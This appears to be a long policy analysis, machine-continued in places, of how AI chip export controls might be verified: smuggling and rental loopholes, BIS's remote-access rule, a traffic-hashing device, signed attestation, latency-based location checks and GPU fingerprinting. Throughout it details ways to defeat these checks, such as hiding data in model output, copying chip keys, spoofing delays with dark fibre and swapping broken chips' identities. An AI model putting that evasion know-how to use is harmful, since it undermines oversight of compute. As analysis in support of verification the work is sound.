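Continuous records could shorten the delay in detecting a removal from weeks to hours. Suppose five crews of smugglers each remove two servers an hour from the example hall, ten hours a day. At 100 servers a day, they empty the hall in ten days. If inspections happen at random, every 30 days on average, the chance that an inspector arrives during those ten days is 28 per cent.

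Now suppose the verifier receives tag readings every hour. On the first day, 100 tags disappear, which would be hard to overlook because the hall usually has only about 25 false alarms for missing tags in a month. If somebody reaches the building two days after the first alarm and can stop the work, 200 servers will be gone and 800 will remain. If the verifier receives the readings only once a week, the first alarm may come after seven days, and the same response would save only 100 servers.

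This works only if the smugglers take the tags with the servers. They could peel off the tags and leave them in the racks, where the reader would still detect them. The door contacts would record an unusual number of openings, but the operator could attribute those to a large upgrade. Like a shipment tracker, a tag is useful only with separate evidence that it is still attached to the server.

An operator who controls the sensors can hide a move more easily. The shell companies in The Information's report would presumably have run their own door sensors and tag readers, so they could have kept sending normal readings from an empty hall, or switched everything off and reported a power failure. Even if the verifier controlled the sensors and they stopped sending messages, someone would have to visit the site to find out whether a network switch had failed or the servers had been removed.

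That person also needs the right to enter the building and stop the lorries. A manufacturer in Taiwan or an agency in Washington does not automatically have that right in Malaysia, so after an alarm they would have to contact the local police or customs service quickly and persuade them to act.

Door and tag records would not have revealed that a rack was going to Shanghai, and knowing where hardware went is not enough to recover it. Malaysian customs could seize 102 servers because they were still at the airport. When Gigabyte learned where its rack had reportedly gone, it said it would stop further shipments to the Malaysian customer if it found that the customer had broken their agreement.

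## Chips that stay in place while the computing is done for or by someone else

A Chinese company can use Nvidia's best accelerators without bringing them to China by renting them in a Malaysian data centre and sending its work there over the internet. Every tag, door and badge record at the site will be correct, and an inspector will find every server in its rack. An operator can also mislead the verifier by moving its declared work to hidden servers that were never on the inventory, which frees the accelerators the inspector has counted for other work.

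### How renting became the easier route

In January 2009 BIS advised that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to US export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reason, which was that the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology.

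In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that BIS did not expressly say whether renting computing time to such an entity counted. Chinese companies could apparently still rent the chips they could no longer buy. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, and data centres in the region sold computing to customers in China.

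The same article suggests that some of the chips also went on to China. Import figures cannot show how many, because a rack looks the same at customs whether a Malaysian operator will rent it to a Shanghai company or someone will fly it to Shanghai. Reports about individual companies can be just as ambiguous. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions Nvidia B300 accelerators in a data centre that China Telecom used. Somebody diverted the accelerators if the data centre is in China, but if it is in another country, they may have been where their owner said they were.

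Earlier in 2026, BIS was fairly lenient towards existing sites. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes BIS guidance telling genuine data centre operators that they could keep using and servicing their chips until further notice. The interim final rule of November 2026 is much stricter.

### Twelve million TPP

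Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

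TPP stands for total processing performance. It is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it operates on. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit values as with 16-bit values, so its TPP, which multiplies speed by bit length, is about 15,800 in both cases. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips, so the threshold of 12,000,000 is equivalent to about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). The Vanguard USA cites a rounder figure of 750 from the news site TechCrunch. In the example hall, a customer would cross the threshold with 95 of the 1,000 servers. Newer accelerators have higher ratings, so fewer are needed to reach it.

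WilmerHale considers the threshold low. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the government published in January 2025 and never enforced, would have let exporters send one recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. However, the old limit counted shipments, while the new one counts access.

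TPP is also a rate, not an amount of computing. Read literally, the rule would let a Chinese company rent 700 H100s for a year (about 6.1 million accelerator-hours), but renting 800 for a week (134,400 accelerator-hours) would exceed the threshold.

BIS says an older restriction already applies if a restricted company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia told operators in November that 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. An operator could follow that instruction and still be far above the new threshold:

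| H100s available to restricted companies | Share of the site | Aggregate TPP | More than half the site? | Over 12 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 of 8,000 | 9% | 11.1 million | No | No |
| 800 of 8,000 | 10% | 12.6 million | No | Yes |
| 3,920 of 8,000 | 49% | 61.9 million | No | Yes |
| 500 of 900 | 56% | 7.9 million | Yes | No |

The physical records would be identical in all three of the example hall's rows.

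The rule adds up the computing in "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's accelerators between them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes linked data centers as separate sites with a network connection that lets them operate as a single pool. Two sites with 400 H100s each for the same Chinese customer might therefore need no licence until somebody connects them. To check whether sites are linked, a verifier has to know how the operator's network distributes jobs.

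The rule applies to whoever possesses the hardware, including operators that had no part in importing it and US companies that run data centres. It also covers installed chips, because BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)". An operator can therefore make a transfer just by signing a new customer.

### Finding out who the customer works for

Exporters must check how a foreign data centre vets its customers and their owners, but summaries of the rule differ on what happens if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information. Holland & Knight and WilmerHale say that the exporter is then presumed to know of a prohibited use, while The National Law Review calls this a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. Under either reading, an exporter that ignores the missing information takes a serious legal risk.

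Ownership checks are useful against a Chinese company that rents through its own subsidiary, but less so against one that hires an independent intermediary. If a Singaporean start-up with Singaporean owners rents 1,000 H100s to train an advanced model for a company in Shenzhen, the operator's file on the start-up can be accurate and still not reveal the Shenzhen company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule still covers customers who train or provide models for restricted companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know who their customers' customers are, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to ask.

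An exemption covers commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which products an online shop displays. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, and the computing must serve no other purpose. Whether the arrangement is legal therefore depends on the software the chips run. The same accelerators could switch from ranking products to training a chatbot within a day, and the change would not appear in the operator's contract with the customer.

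### Objections to the rule

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed a new law. Congress did not pass the bill. According to The Vanguard USA, BIS argues that the new control is "a logical extension of existing controls".

Lawyers also dispute BIS's claim that the phrase "for an entity" has covered main remote users since 2023. BIS says companies in violation should report themselves, but Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about earlier deployments contestable. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice have an understandable complaint, though that advice concerned cloud computing in general and came long before the chip controls.

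Data centres that already supply "significant" computing to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence. According to WilmerHale, the rule does not specify which prohibition the licence would lift or define "significant" for this purpose, although BIS seems to have the 12 million threshold in mind. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January.

BIS (2026) announced that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce Department official, said it was unprecedented for BIS to distance itself from a rule in this way, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips*, which summarizes a South China Morning Post article. He thought it might point to a breakdown in coordination between agencies. If so, operators may find it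 hard to predict how strictly BIS will enforce the rule.

### Servers that nobody declared

Suppose an operator tells an inspector that 320 accelerators in the example hall will spend 90 days on a permitted job. The operator instead runs the job on 40 undeclared servers in a former factory and shows the inspector the genuine results, while the 320 accelerators in the hall do something else for 691,200 accelerator-hours. The inspector has an accurate inventory of the hall, unbroken seals and a finished job, but would have the same evidence if the factory were empty and the hall had run the job.

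As in the earlier example of an incomplete baseline inventory, only evidence from outside the hall can expose the other 40 servers. The best place to start is the manufacturer's production and sales records, adjusted for servers that were scrapped or resold. These records do not show where the 40 servers are, and they omit servers from any manufacturer that does not share its records, which might be numerous in a country that makes its own accelerators.

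Electricity use is a good clue to a hidden site only if the site is large. At 14 kilowatts each, the 40 servers would draw 560 kilowatts, which a former factory might well have drawn when it was running. A hidden copy of the whole example hall would need 14 megawatts, plus power for cooling. It would probably also need a new grid connection, large transformers and rooftop cooling equipment, so the power company, the builders and anyone with satellite images could notice it. The operator can make the servers harder to find by spreading them over 25 factories, if the jobs do not need fast connections between factories.

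Power records would be more useful if data centres had to report their load. A US Senate bill released in September 2026 would require this, according to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026). The bill's separate protections for electricity customers cover data centres and similar sites only if they draw at least 20 megawatts, alone or together with others under the same ownership. If the reporting duty had the same threshold, it could easily miss a single site the size of the example hall.

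Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. The two figures are more useful together, because unusually high power use can point to hidden servers and unusually low use can point to missing ones. A company that declares 1,000 servers but draws 25 megawatts has either very inefficient cooling or more hardware than it declared. But the company supplies both figures, so Malaysia would need to check them against customs and power-company records. The rule would also reveal little about a warehouse that nobody has registered as a data centre.

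### Job records, power meters and network logs

At a known site, the most detailed evidence of use usually comes from the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to accelerators. It records which account ran each job, on which accelerators and for how long. Combined with customer checks, these records can show that one company controls several customers with separate contracts. Four customers with 200 H100s each are individually well below 12 million TPP, but a Chinese parent company that controls all four has access to 800 accelerators and about 12.6 million TPP.

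Scheduler records are weak evidence because the operator runs the scheduler and can rename an account. Even accurate records give only the account's name and the job's label, not who is using the account or what the model is for.

A power meter that the verifier controls can expose some false scheduler records. If the records say that half of the example hall was idle all night but the meter shows nearly full load, the verifier has reason to question the records. The meter is little help if the operator lies about who the customer is instead of the hours, since a server uses the same power for a permitted customer as for a prohibited one. It may also miss small jobs. The 95 servers that reach the threshold draw about 1.3 megawatts, less than a tenth of the hall's load, and ordinary changes in demand could hide that.

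Network logs record which addresses exchange data with the data centre, and how much. Regular traffic with a Chinese company's offices would be a strong lead. But a customer can easily send its traffic through a server in another country, and then the log contains only that server's address. Encryption usually hides the content. The verifier needs a way to check what the accelerators computed without reading the customers' data or the operator's trade secrets.

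### A proposal to record all cluster traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would sit on every data connection between a cluster of AI servers and the outside world. It would give the verifier a hash of everything that enters or leaves. The operator would keep the data itself and would have to produce it on request. A packet, one of the small units in which networks send data, would leave the cluster roughly like this:

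1. The device overwrites the parts of the packet's header that the operator could otherwise choose freely and use to hide a message.
2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them cannot carry a message either.
3. It hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends only the hash to the verifier.
4. Months later, the verifier picks some hashes and asks for the matching data. The operator sends the data to a separate facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same output.

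The operator cannot substitute other data in step 4 because the substitute's hash would not match. The verifier does not see the data directly and trusts the facility to do the check.

Some of the header values in step 1 must be unpredictable, or attackers could hijack connections. If the operator or the verifier chose these values alone, it could use them to send secret messages. Their machines therefore each commit to a random number before revealing it, and the device combines the two numbers. Neither side can steer the result once the other has committed.

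Passive optical splitters also remove the need for a chip that both sides trust. They divide the light in a fibre, so the operator can see exactly what the verifier receives, and each side can check the other's equipment. This is a considerable advantage over methods that rely on a secret key inside an accelerator, because a government may suspect that the manufacturer or a rival state has compromised the chip.

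The aim is to stop an operator from getting the results of undeclared work out of the cluster, not to stop the work itself. Cankaya and colleagues accept that some hidden communication will remain and estimate how much. The largest channel is the text that AI models generate. Two honest runs can differ slightly because of rounding in the hardware, so the checking facility has to tolerate small differences, and an operator can hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). For 200,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens per second:

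0.1 × 2,000 × 200,000 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, the operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. In the example hall, which has 8,000 accelerators, it would take about 58 days. Both figures are worst cases that assume every accelerator works at full capacity and the operator controls every output. The leak would shrink towards zero if the models always gave exactly the same output for the same input. The paper cites recent progress on this, including software released by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

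Faked hardware failures are a much smaller problem. The operator can send about 13 bits with each one by choosing where an answer breaks off. With 96 failures a day among 200,000 accelerators, that is only about a thousand bits a day. But that is enough for a short message, so the device would not prevent an operator from secretly running a long calculation and sending out a yes-or-no result.

The design would need many other components. Cankaya and colleagues leave the repeat computation in step 4 to other researchers, along with the question of which workloads an agreement should allow. They assume the traffic is mostly AI models' answers to customers, so a cluster that only trains models would need a separate analysis. They have simulated the device in software but have not built it. The simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical data centre connection carries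 100 billion. They cite existing equipment that performs some of the same tasks at full speed, and expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

The proposal would also do little about the Singaporean start-up in the earlier example. The device checks what the accelerators computed, not who benefits, so if the start-up declares its training job accurately, the hashes will match and the repeat computation will succeed. The verifier would still need the customer files to find out who that is.

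The device is useful only if data has no other way out of the building, which is why physical custody evidence matters here. An employee could copy a model onto a hard drive and carry it out in a bag, or connect an unrecorded cable. Cankaya and colleagues assume that somebody monitors the building for this but do not explain how. Door sensors, exit searches and seals on cable ducts would be a reasonable start, though they would not detect a hidden radio transmitter or signals sent through the power lines.

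The proposal does not cover undeclared hardware elsewhere, which might help an operator defeat the device. The design does not limit hidden messages in incoming data, so the operator in the earlier example could use the 40 servers in the factory to compute the answers to the permitted job, then hide those answers in the requests it sends to the hall. The hall's accelerators would only have to pass the answers on and would be free for other work. The hashes would match, and a repeat computation would give the same answers. The verifier would be wrong about what the hall had been doing, although the operator would still have to get the results of the other work out through the remaining narrow channels.

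## Identifying and locating the chip electronically

Tags and seals identify a server's case, and a network log identifies an address. A verifier can identify the accelerators inside the case remotely by using a secret number stored in each chip. The verifier can also time a chip's response to set an upper limit on its distance.

### How a chip signs for itself

An accelerator that supports attestation holds a private key, a long number that should never leave the chip. Only the private key can produce the chip's signature, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The manufacturer signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. A director at the chipmaker Infineon told Semiconductor Engineering that the company installs its keys at the factory. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs also get a certificate during manufacture, according to CafeF's *Không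 gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of a Register report.

A check then has four steps:

1. The verifier sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before, called a challenge.
2. The chip signs the challenge together with a report on its configuration.
3. The chip returns the report, the signature and its certificate.
4. The verifier checks the manufacturer's signature on the certificate, then the chip's signature on the challenge and the report.

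The challenge has to be new each time, or the operator could record one reply and replay it for years after the chip had gone. The report matters because someone may have altered the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. According to Converge Digest, Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, checks both a GPU's identity and whether it is running approved firmware.

A valid signature shows that a device with access to the key answered just now, but it doesn't show where the device is or which case it is in.

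### One signed record for the label, the tag and the chips

An inspector can connect a case to its chips by making a combined record during the first inventory. The inspector reads the label and radio tag on server 467, plugs in a cable, makes sure the server has no other network connection, and collects a signed reply from each of the eight accelerators. The record lists the case's serial number, the tag number, the eight public keys, the rack and the date. The inspector and the operator sign it, and the verifier keeps a copy. Neither side can then change an entry without invalidating the signatures.

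At a later visit, the inspector repeats the readings and compares them with the record:

| Label and tag | Replies over the cable | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 467 | The eight recorded chips | Nothing has changed |
| 467 | The eight chips recorded for server 212 | Somebody exchanged the labels, or all the chips |
| 467 | Seven recorded chips and one new one | A repair, which should have a work order |
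| 467 | Seven recorded chips and one from server 212 | Somebody moved a part between servers |
| 467 | Eight genuine chips that are on no list | Undeclared hardware in a declared case |
| 467 | No reply | The server is switched off, broken or a dummy |

The dummies in the Super Micro case would have been in the last row, however good their stickers were. The verifier could also have used the keys to identify the processors relabelled "SANDKYAN", but only with a list of keys from the manufacturer, because nobody had made a combined record of those goods.

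Every repair that replaces an accelerator requires an update to the record, and the verifier should not accept an update signed only by the operator. The new accelerator's own certificate can identify it.

### Turning a delay into a distance

In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed using signed replies to locate AI chips. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* relies on landmarks, which are trusted servers in known places. A landmark sends a challenge and starts a clock. When the reply arrives, the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. The reply cannot have travelled faster than light, so:

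distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 in a vacuum. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most five milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km over fibre, or within 1,500 km if the operator could somehow use a straight radio link. The chip also needs time to compute its signature, and each millisecond of that adds 100 km to the fibre limit.

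IAPS illustrates this with real network measurements and a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, which puts the chip within 933 km of the landmark and makes a location in China implausible. From Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds, so the limit is 4,848 km. That circle includes both Shanghai and Tokyo. The verifier therefore cannot rule out China and has a reason to investigate, but has not shown that the chip is there.

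With several landmarks, the chip must be inside all the circles, which narrows the area. IAPS cites methods with a median error below 10 km with many well-placed landmarks, though it gives a range of 10 to 1,000 km for the approach overall. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) quotes an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, of about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Even an error of 10 km is too large to tell one building from its neighbour.

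Accuracy also depends on the route the signal takes. In the data IAPS used, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A delay of 356 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 35,600 km of the landmark. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so that reply to a landmark in Seoul would not have narrowed down the chip's location.

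IAPS thinks a few dozen landmarks would be enough to check that chips are outside restricted countries, and estimates that the network would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

### Slow replies, fast replies and copied keys

Suppose an operator in Shanghai wants a chip there to appear to be in Tokyo when measured from the Osaka landmark. The reply would have to arrive in about 9.3 milliseconds, but Shanghai is roughly 1,360 km from Osaka, so the round trip would take 13.6 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight fibre. Delaying the reply would only make the chip look farther away.

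An operator who wants to create doubt about a chip's location can still benefit from a slow reply. IAPS suggests a fixed time limit, after which the verifier treats the location as unproven. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends treating slow replies with the same suspicion. This seems right, but honest operators with slow connections will have to prove their chips' location in some other way.

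Inferring a chip's location from reply delays is sound only if the verifier treats each delay as an upper limit on distance. Some methods estimate the chip's most likely position from typical internet delays, and an operator can move that estimate by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. In an experiment that IAPS cites, attackers shifted the apparent location by up to 1,000 km and had a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection.

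A scheme that estimates distance from typical internet delays is also vulnerable to unusually fast replies. An operator can lease dark fibre, which is unused cable with no other traffic to slow the signal. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km away, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Replies can't exceed the speed of light in fibre, but they could arrive sooner than they would over the ordinary internet, making the chip seem closer than it is.

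Only a radio or laser link could beat the fibre limit. In theory, a straight link would carry a signal from Shanghai to Osaka and back in about 9.1 milliseconds, just fast enough for a chip in Shanghai to pass as one in Tokyo, though converting the signal at each end would probably use up the margin. A cautious verifier could use the speed of light in a vacuum for the calculation instead. The limit for the Tokyo chip would then be about 1,400 km, which reaches Shanghai, so the check would no longer clear an honest operator. IAPS expects this kind of failure perhaps more than half the time.

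An attacker could also break into the landmarks. According to IAPS, someone who controls a third of them can shift the estimated location by about 700 km. A landmark near Shanghai would give more precise results for chips in the region, but the Chinese authorities could gain access to it more easily.

A copied key defeats the check even if every landmark is honest. If the operator extracts the key from a chip in Shanghai and puts it on a computer in Tokyo, that computer can sign the challenge and reply within 9.3 milliseconds. The calculation is still correct, but it gives the computer's location instead of the chip's. Without the key, the computer in Tokyo would have to forward the challenge to Shanghai and wait for the signature, and the delay would reveal the forwarding.

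Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design the protection for a chip's key to withstand advanced physical attacks, such as those using laser microscopes or focused ion beams, which can cut into a chip. Each chip has its own key, so hiding the whole example hall this way would mean extracting 8,000 keys, and an attack that ruined each chip would be pointless for someone who wanted to use it. A software flaw that leaked keys from working chips would be much more dangerous.

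An operator could also exploit a broken chip's key. If accelerator A fails while accelerator B still works, the operator could report B as broken, ship it to Shanghai, and use A's extracted key to pretend that A is still running. The number of reported failures would be correct, and only the manufacturer could notice that B never came back. Maarten Bron of the test-equipment firm Keysight told Semiconductor Engineering that identifiers taken from decommissioned hardware could give a GPU "an entirely different life".

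*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes stronger physical protection for future chips, which would make their replies more trustworthy. Ansari argues that governance hardware in general should aim to reveal tampering rather than make it impossible. For location checks, this would mean someone still has to inspect the chips periodically.

### From a prototype to Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

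Researchers have built a rudimentary version of the location ping for H100s, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Nvidia has gone further with Fleet Intelligence, and had demonstrated its location feature privately by December 2025, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. An Nvidia official said the feature would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to locate a chip about as well as other internet-based services can.

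NVIDIA presented the product as an optional service for monitoring GPU health, with an open-source program that customers install themselves. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs objected that a smuggler can decline to take part.

Nvidia has since moved towards requiring the service. It became generally available in May 2026, and by November cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November Nvidia said it would require the software at all non-US neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out accelerators. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will also inspect hardware in person after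 delivery. The company has not announced a start date or penalties. For comparison, customs records suggest that Megaspeed alone imported 136,000 Nvidia processors.

The software runs on Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but offers cryptographic attestation only on the last two, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). That excludes the H100 and H200, which are Hopper chips and make up much of the hardware in the smuggling cases. The H100 prototype suggests that this is not a limit of the chip itself, and in December 2025 Nvidia was looking at ways to support older models.

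TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will check locations during audits. According to CafeF, the software collects measurements, including network delay, and the hardware signs them before they go to Nvidia. The security of this check depends on where the delay is measured. If a program on the operator's server measures it, the operator may be able to change the number before the chip signs it. If Nvidia's server times a signed reply with its own clock, the operator cannot shorten the measured delay.

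Timing the reply at the chip's end has a related weakness. Scott Best of Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that a private data centre could imitate the servers a chip contacts, so that the chip measures its distance to a fake server. He proposes that the servers also prove their identity.

### Recognising a chip by its imperfections

If a key can be copied, a verifier might prefer a feature of the chip that nobody can extract. Two GPUs of the same model differ slightly because manufacturing is not perfectly uniform. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used a web page to tell otherwise identical devices apart by small speed differences between each GPU's processing units. Tee and Happel adapted this general idea to location checks and presented the results at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026.

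One program makes different parts of the GPU race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the parts reach the counter varies from chip to chip, and the program records it as a fingerprint. A number called a seed determines which parts compete in each round and how long they wait first, so a new seed produces a new fingerprint. Before a sale, the manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds. Later the verifier would send one of the unused seeds, check the fingerprint that came back, and time the reply.

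Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on every chip, 480 runs in total. They used eight of every ten runs as the register and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the correct chip 98.8 per cent of the time from a single run, and 100 per cent of the time when they used the better match of two runs (95 per cent confidence interval with a lower bound of 98.5 per cent).

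That is impressive for software that needs no change to the chip, but 24 GPUs is a small sample. An error rate of 1.5 per cent, which is still within the interval, would mean 120 misidentified accelerators in the example hall, and telling 8,000 chips apart is harder than telling 24 apart. The program also always chose the closest match in the register, so the main results do not measure how often it would accept an unregistered chip. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether fingerprints survive transport, power cycling or temperature changes, or whether an attacker could simulate a chip.

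The running time may be the most serious problem for location checks. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an operator who made it 1 per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip another 2,900 km away without detection. Tee and Happel recognise this danger and mention overclocking, or running a chip above its normal speed. Timing a separate, faster ping wouldn't solve the problem, because a nearby decoy could answer the ping while the real chip computed the fingerprint elsewhere.

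Registration would also take almost 12 hours per chip. A daily check for five years needs 1,825 seeds, and the manufacturer would have to run the program eight times for each seed before selling the chip.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes another test that combines a GPU fingerprint with round-trip times, here measured to public measurement servers. The times ruled out nine of 11 false data-centre locations and were consistent with the true one. Of the 169 servers that responded, one replied impossibly fast, apparently because its registered location was wrong, so the servers' locations need to be verified too.

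### A relabelled, a stored and a removed server

A ping can locate a chip only to within a region, and the chip must be switched on, connected and running cooperative software. A passive tag or a battery-powered door sensor works when the server is off and can point to a particular rack, but it does not identify the chip. The two methods fail in different situations, so it is worth combining them.

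| Server | Tags, doors and seals | Signed replies and pings | Combination that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled: a dummy has 467's label and tag | Normal readings | No reply from 467's chips | Combined record, checked over a cable |
| Stored: 467 is switched off in a box | Tag readable, seal intact | No reply | Signed replies before storage, then a seal and random checks |
| Removed: 467 left through the dock | Door opening, missing tag | Replies stop | Missing tag and silence at the same time |

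The dummy in the first row is harder to catch if the real server 467 is still running elsewhere in the same city. The real server's chips can answer every ping with valid signatures and plausible delays, so both sets of records look normal. The inspector has to disconnect the case labelled 467 from the network and query it over a cable.

A stored server is switched off and cannot reply, so a missing reply does not show whether it is still there. If the Blackwell processors that Nvidia's teams did not see at Megaspeed's data centres were in boxes, Fleet Intelligence could not have found them. The inspector would have to collect signed replies from each server once, then switch it off and seal it. On later visits, the inspector could check the seals and power up a random sample.

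A server may also stop replying because it has failed, which happens every month in a working hall. If the technician in the earlier timeline had left 467's tag in the rack, its lack of reply would have looked like another failure. To limit how long a theft can pass as a breakdown, the verifier can set a deadline, for example seven days, after which the operator must get the server to reply, show it to an inspector or produce a receipt from the manufacturer.

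The usual sign that a server has been removed is that its chips stop replying to pings. The verifier can't count on a reply from the new location, such as Shanghai, because smugglers have no reason to reinstall the software and can keep the server off the internet. If someone does connect the server and its chips answer, the reply is strong evidence of removal.

Mark Tehranipoor of the security firm Caspia Technologies described an intermediate method to Semiconductor Engineering. Systems ping their neighbours, which makes it possible to detect when a server leaves the group, even if nobody knows where the group is. This would catch a technician who steals one server. It would be less useful against the smugglers in The Information's report, who dismantled a whole data centre and could have reassembled the group in China.

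### Privacy, security and backdoors

Operators may not want the manufacturer or a foreign government to know where their hardware is or how they use it. IAPS says its proposal lets owners prove roughly where their chips are and does not allow invasive monitoring without their involvement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a chip could measure its own location and report only that it is in a permitted area. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how heavily each GPU is used. Its program is open source, so customers can check what it sends, and Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia does not automatically receive every customer's location data. A location check needs only a signed reply and a time, so an operator could reasonably accept the check and object to the other data collection.

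The most secure data centres have no internet connection, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an unsolved problem for location pings. The verifier could put a landmark inside the building, which would also make the measurement more precise. Seals and inspectors would then have to ensure that the operator did not move the landmark together with the chips.

China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could be backdoors that give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denies it, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Jacobs reports that Fleet Intelligence can only monitor GPUs, not switch them off. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says location verification "doesn't really add a new attack surface". He distinguishes it from geofencing, which disables a chip outside an approved area and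 could let an attacker, or the body in charge, shut chips down.

The distinction is sound, but customers have some reason to worry that one will lead to the other. IAPS discusses disabling or slowing down chips whose location can't be verified, and O'Gara and colleagues mention deactivating chips in countries under export controls. Open-source monitoring software doesn't fully answer the backdoor objection, because customers can read the program they install on the server but not necessarily the firmware inside the GPU.

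## The Chip Security Act and what it accepts as verification

Nvidia chose to require Fleet Intelligence at non-US neoclouds and could drop the requirement. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make the Commerce Department require some form of verification for advanced data-centre chips that go abroad. A location ping would qualify, and a periodic inventory or a statement from a US company might too. As of 4 December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law, but Congress had not passed it.

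### From a House bill to the defence package

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and six other members from both parties. Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version. On 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment became public, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the indictment gave the effort new urgency.

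Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by the office of Senator Jim Banks, cited several sources who expected the Senate version to include the Chip Security Act. Two related bills were to go with it: the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China and Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment.

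On 4 December, Eastland reported for Bloomberg that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach all three bills. The day before, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval they needed. Eastland's sources said the bills had changed little and expected the final text within days.

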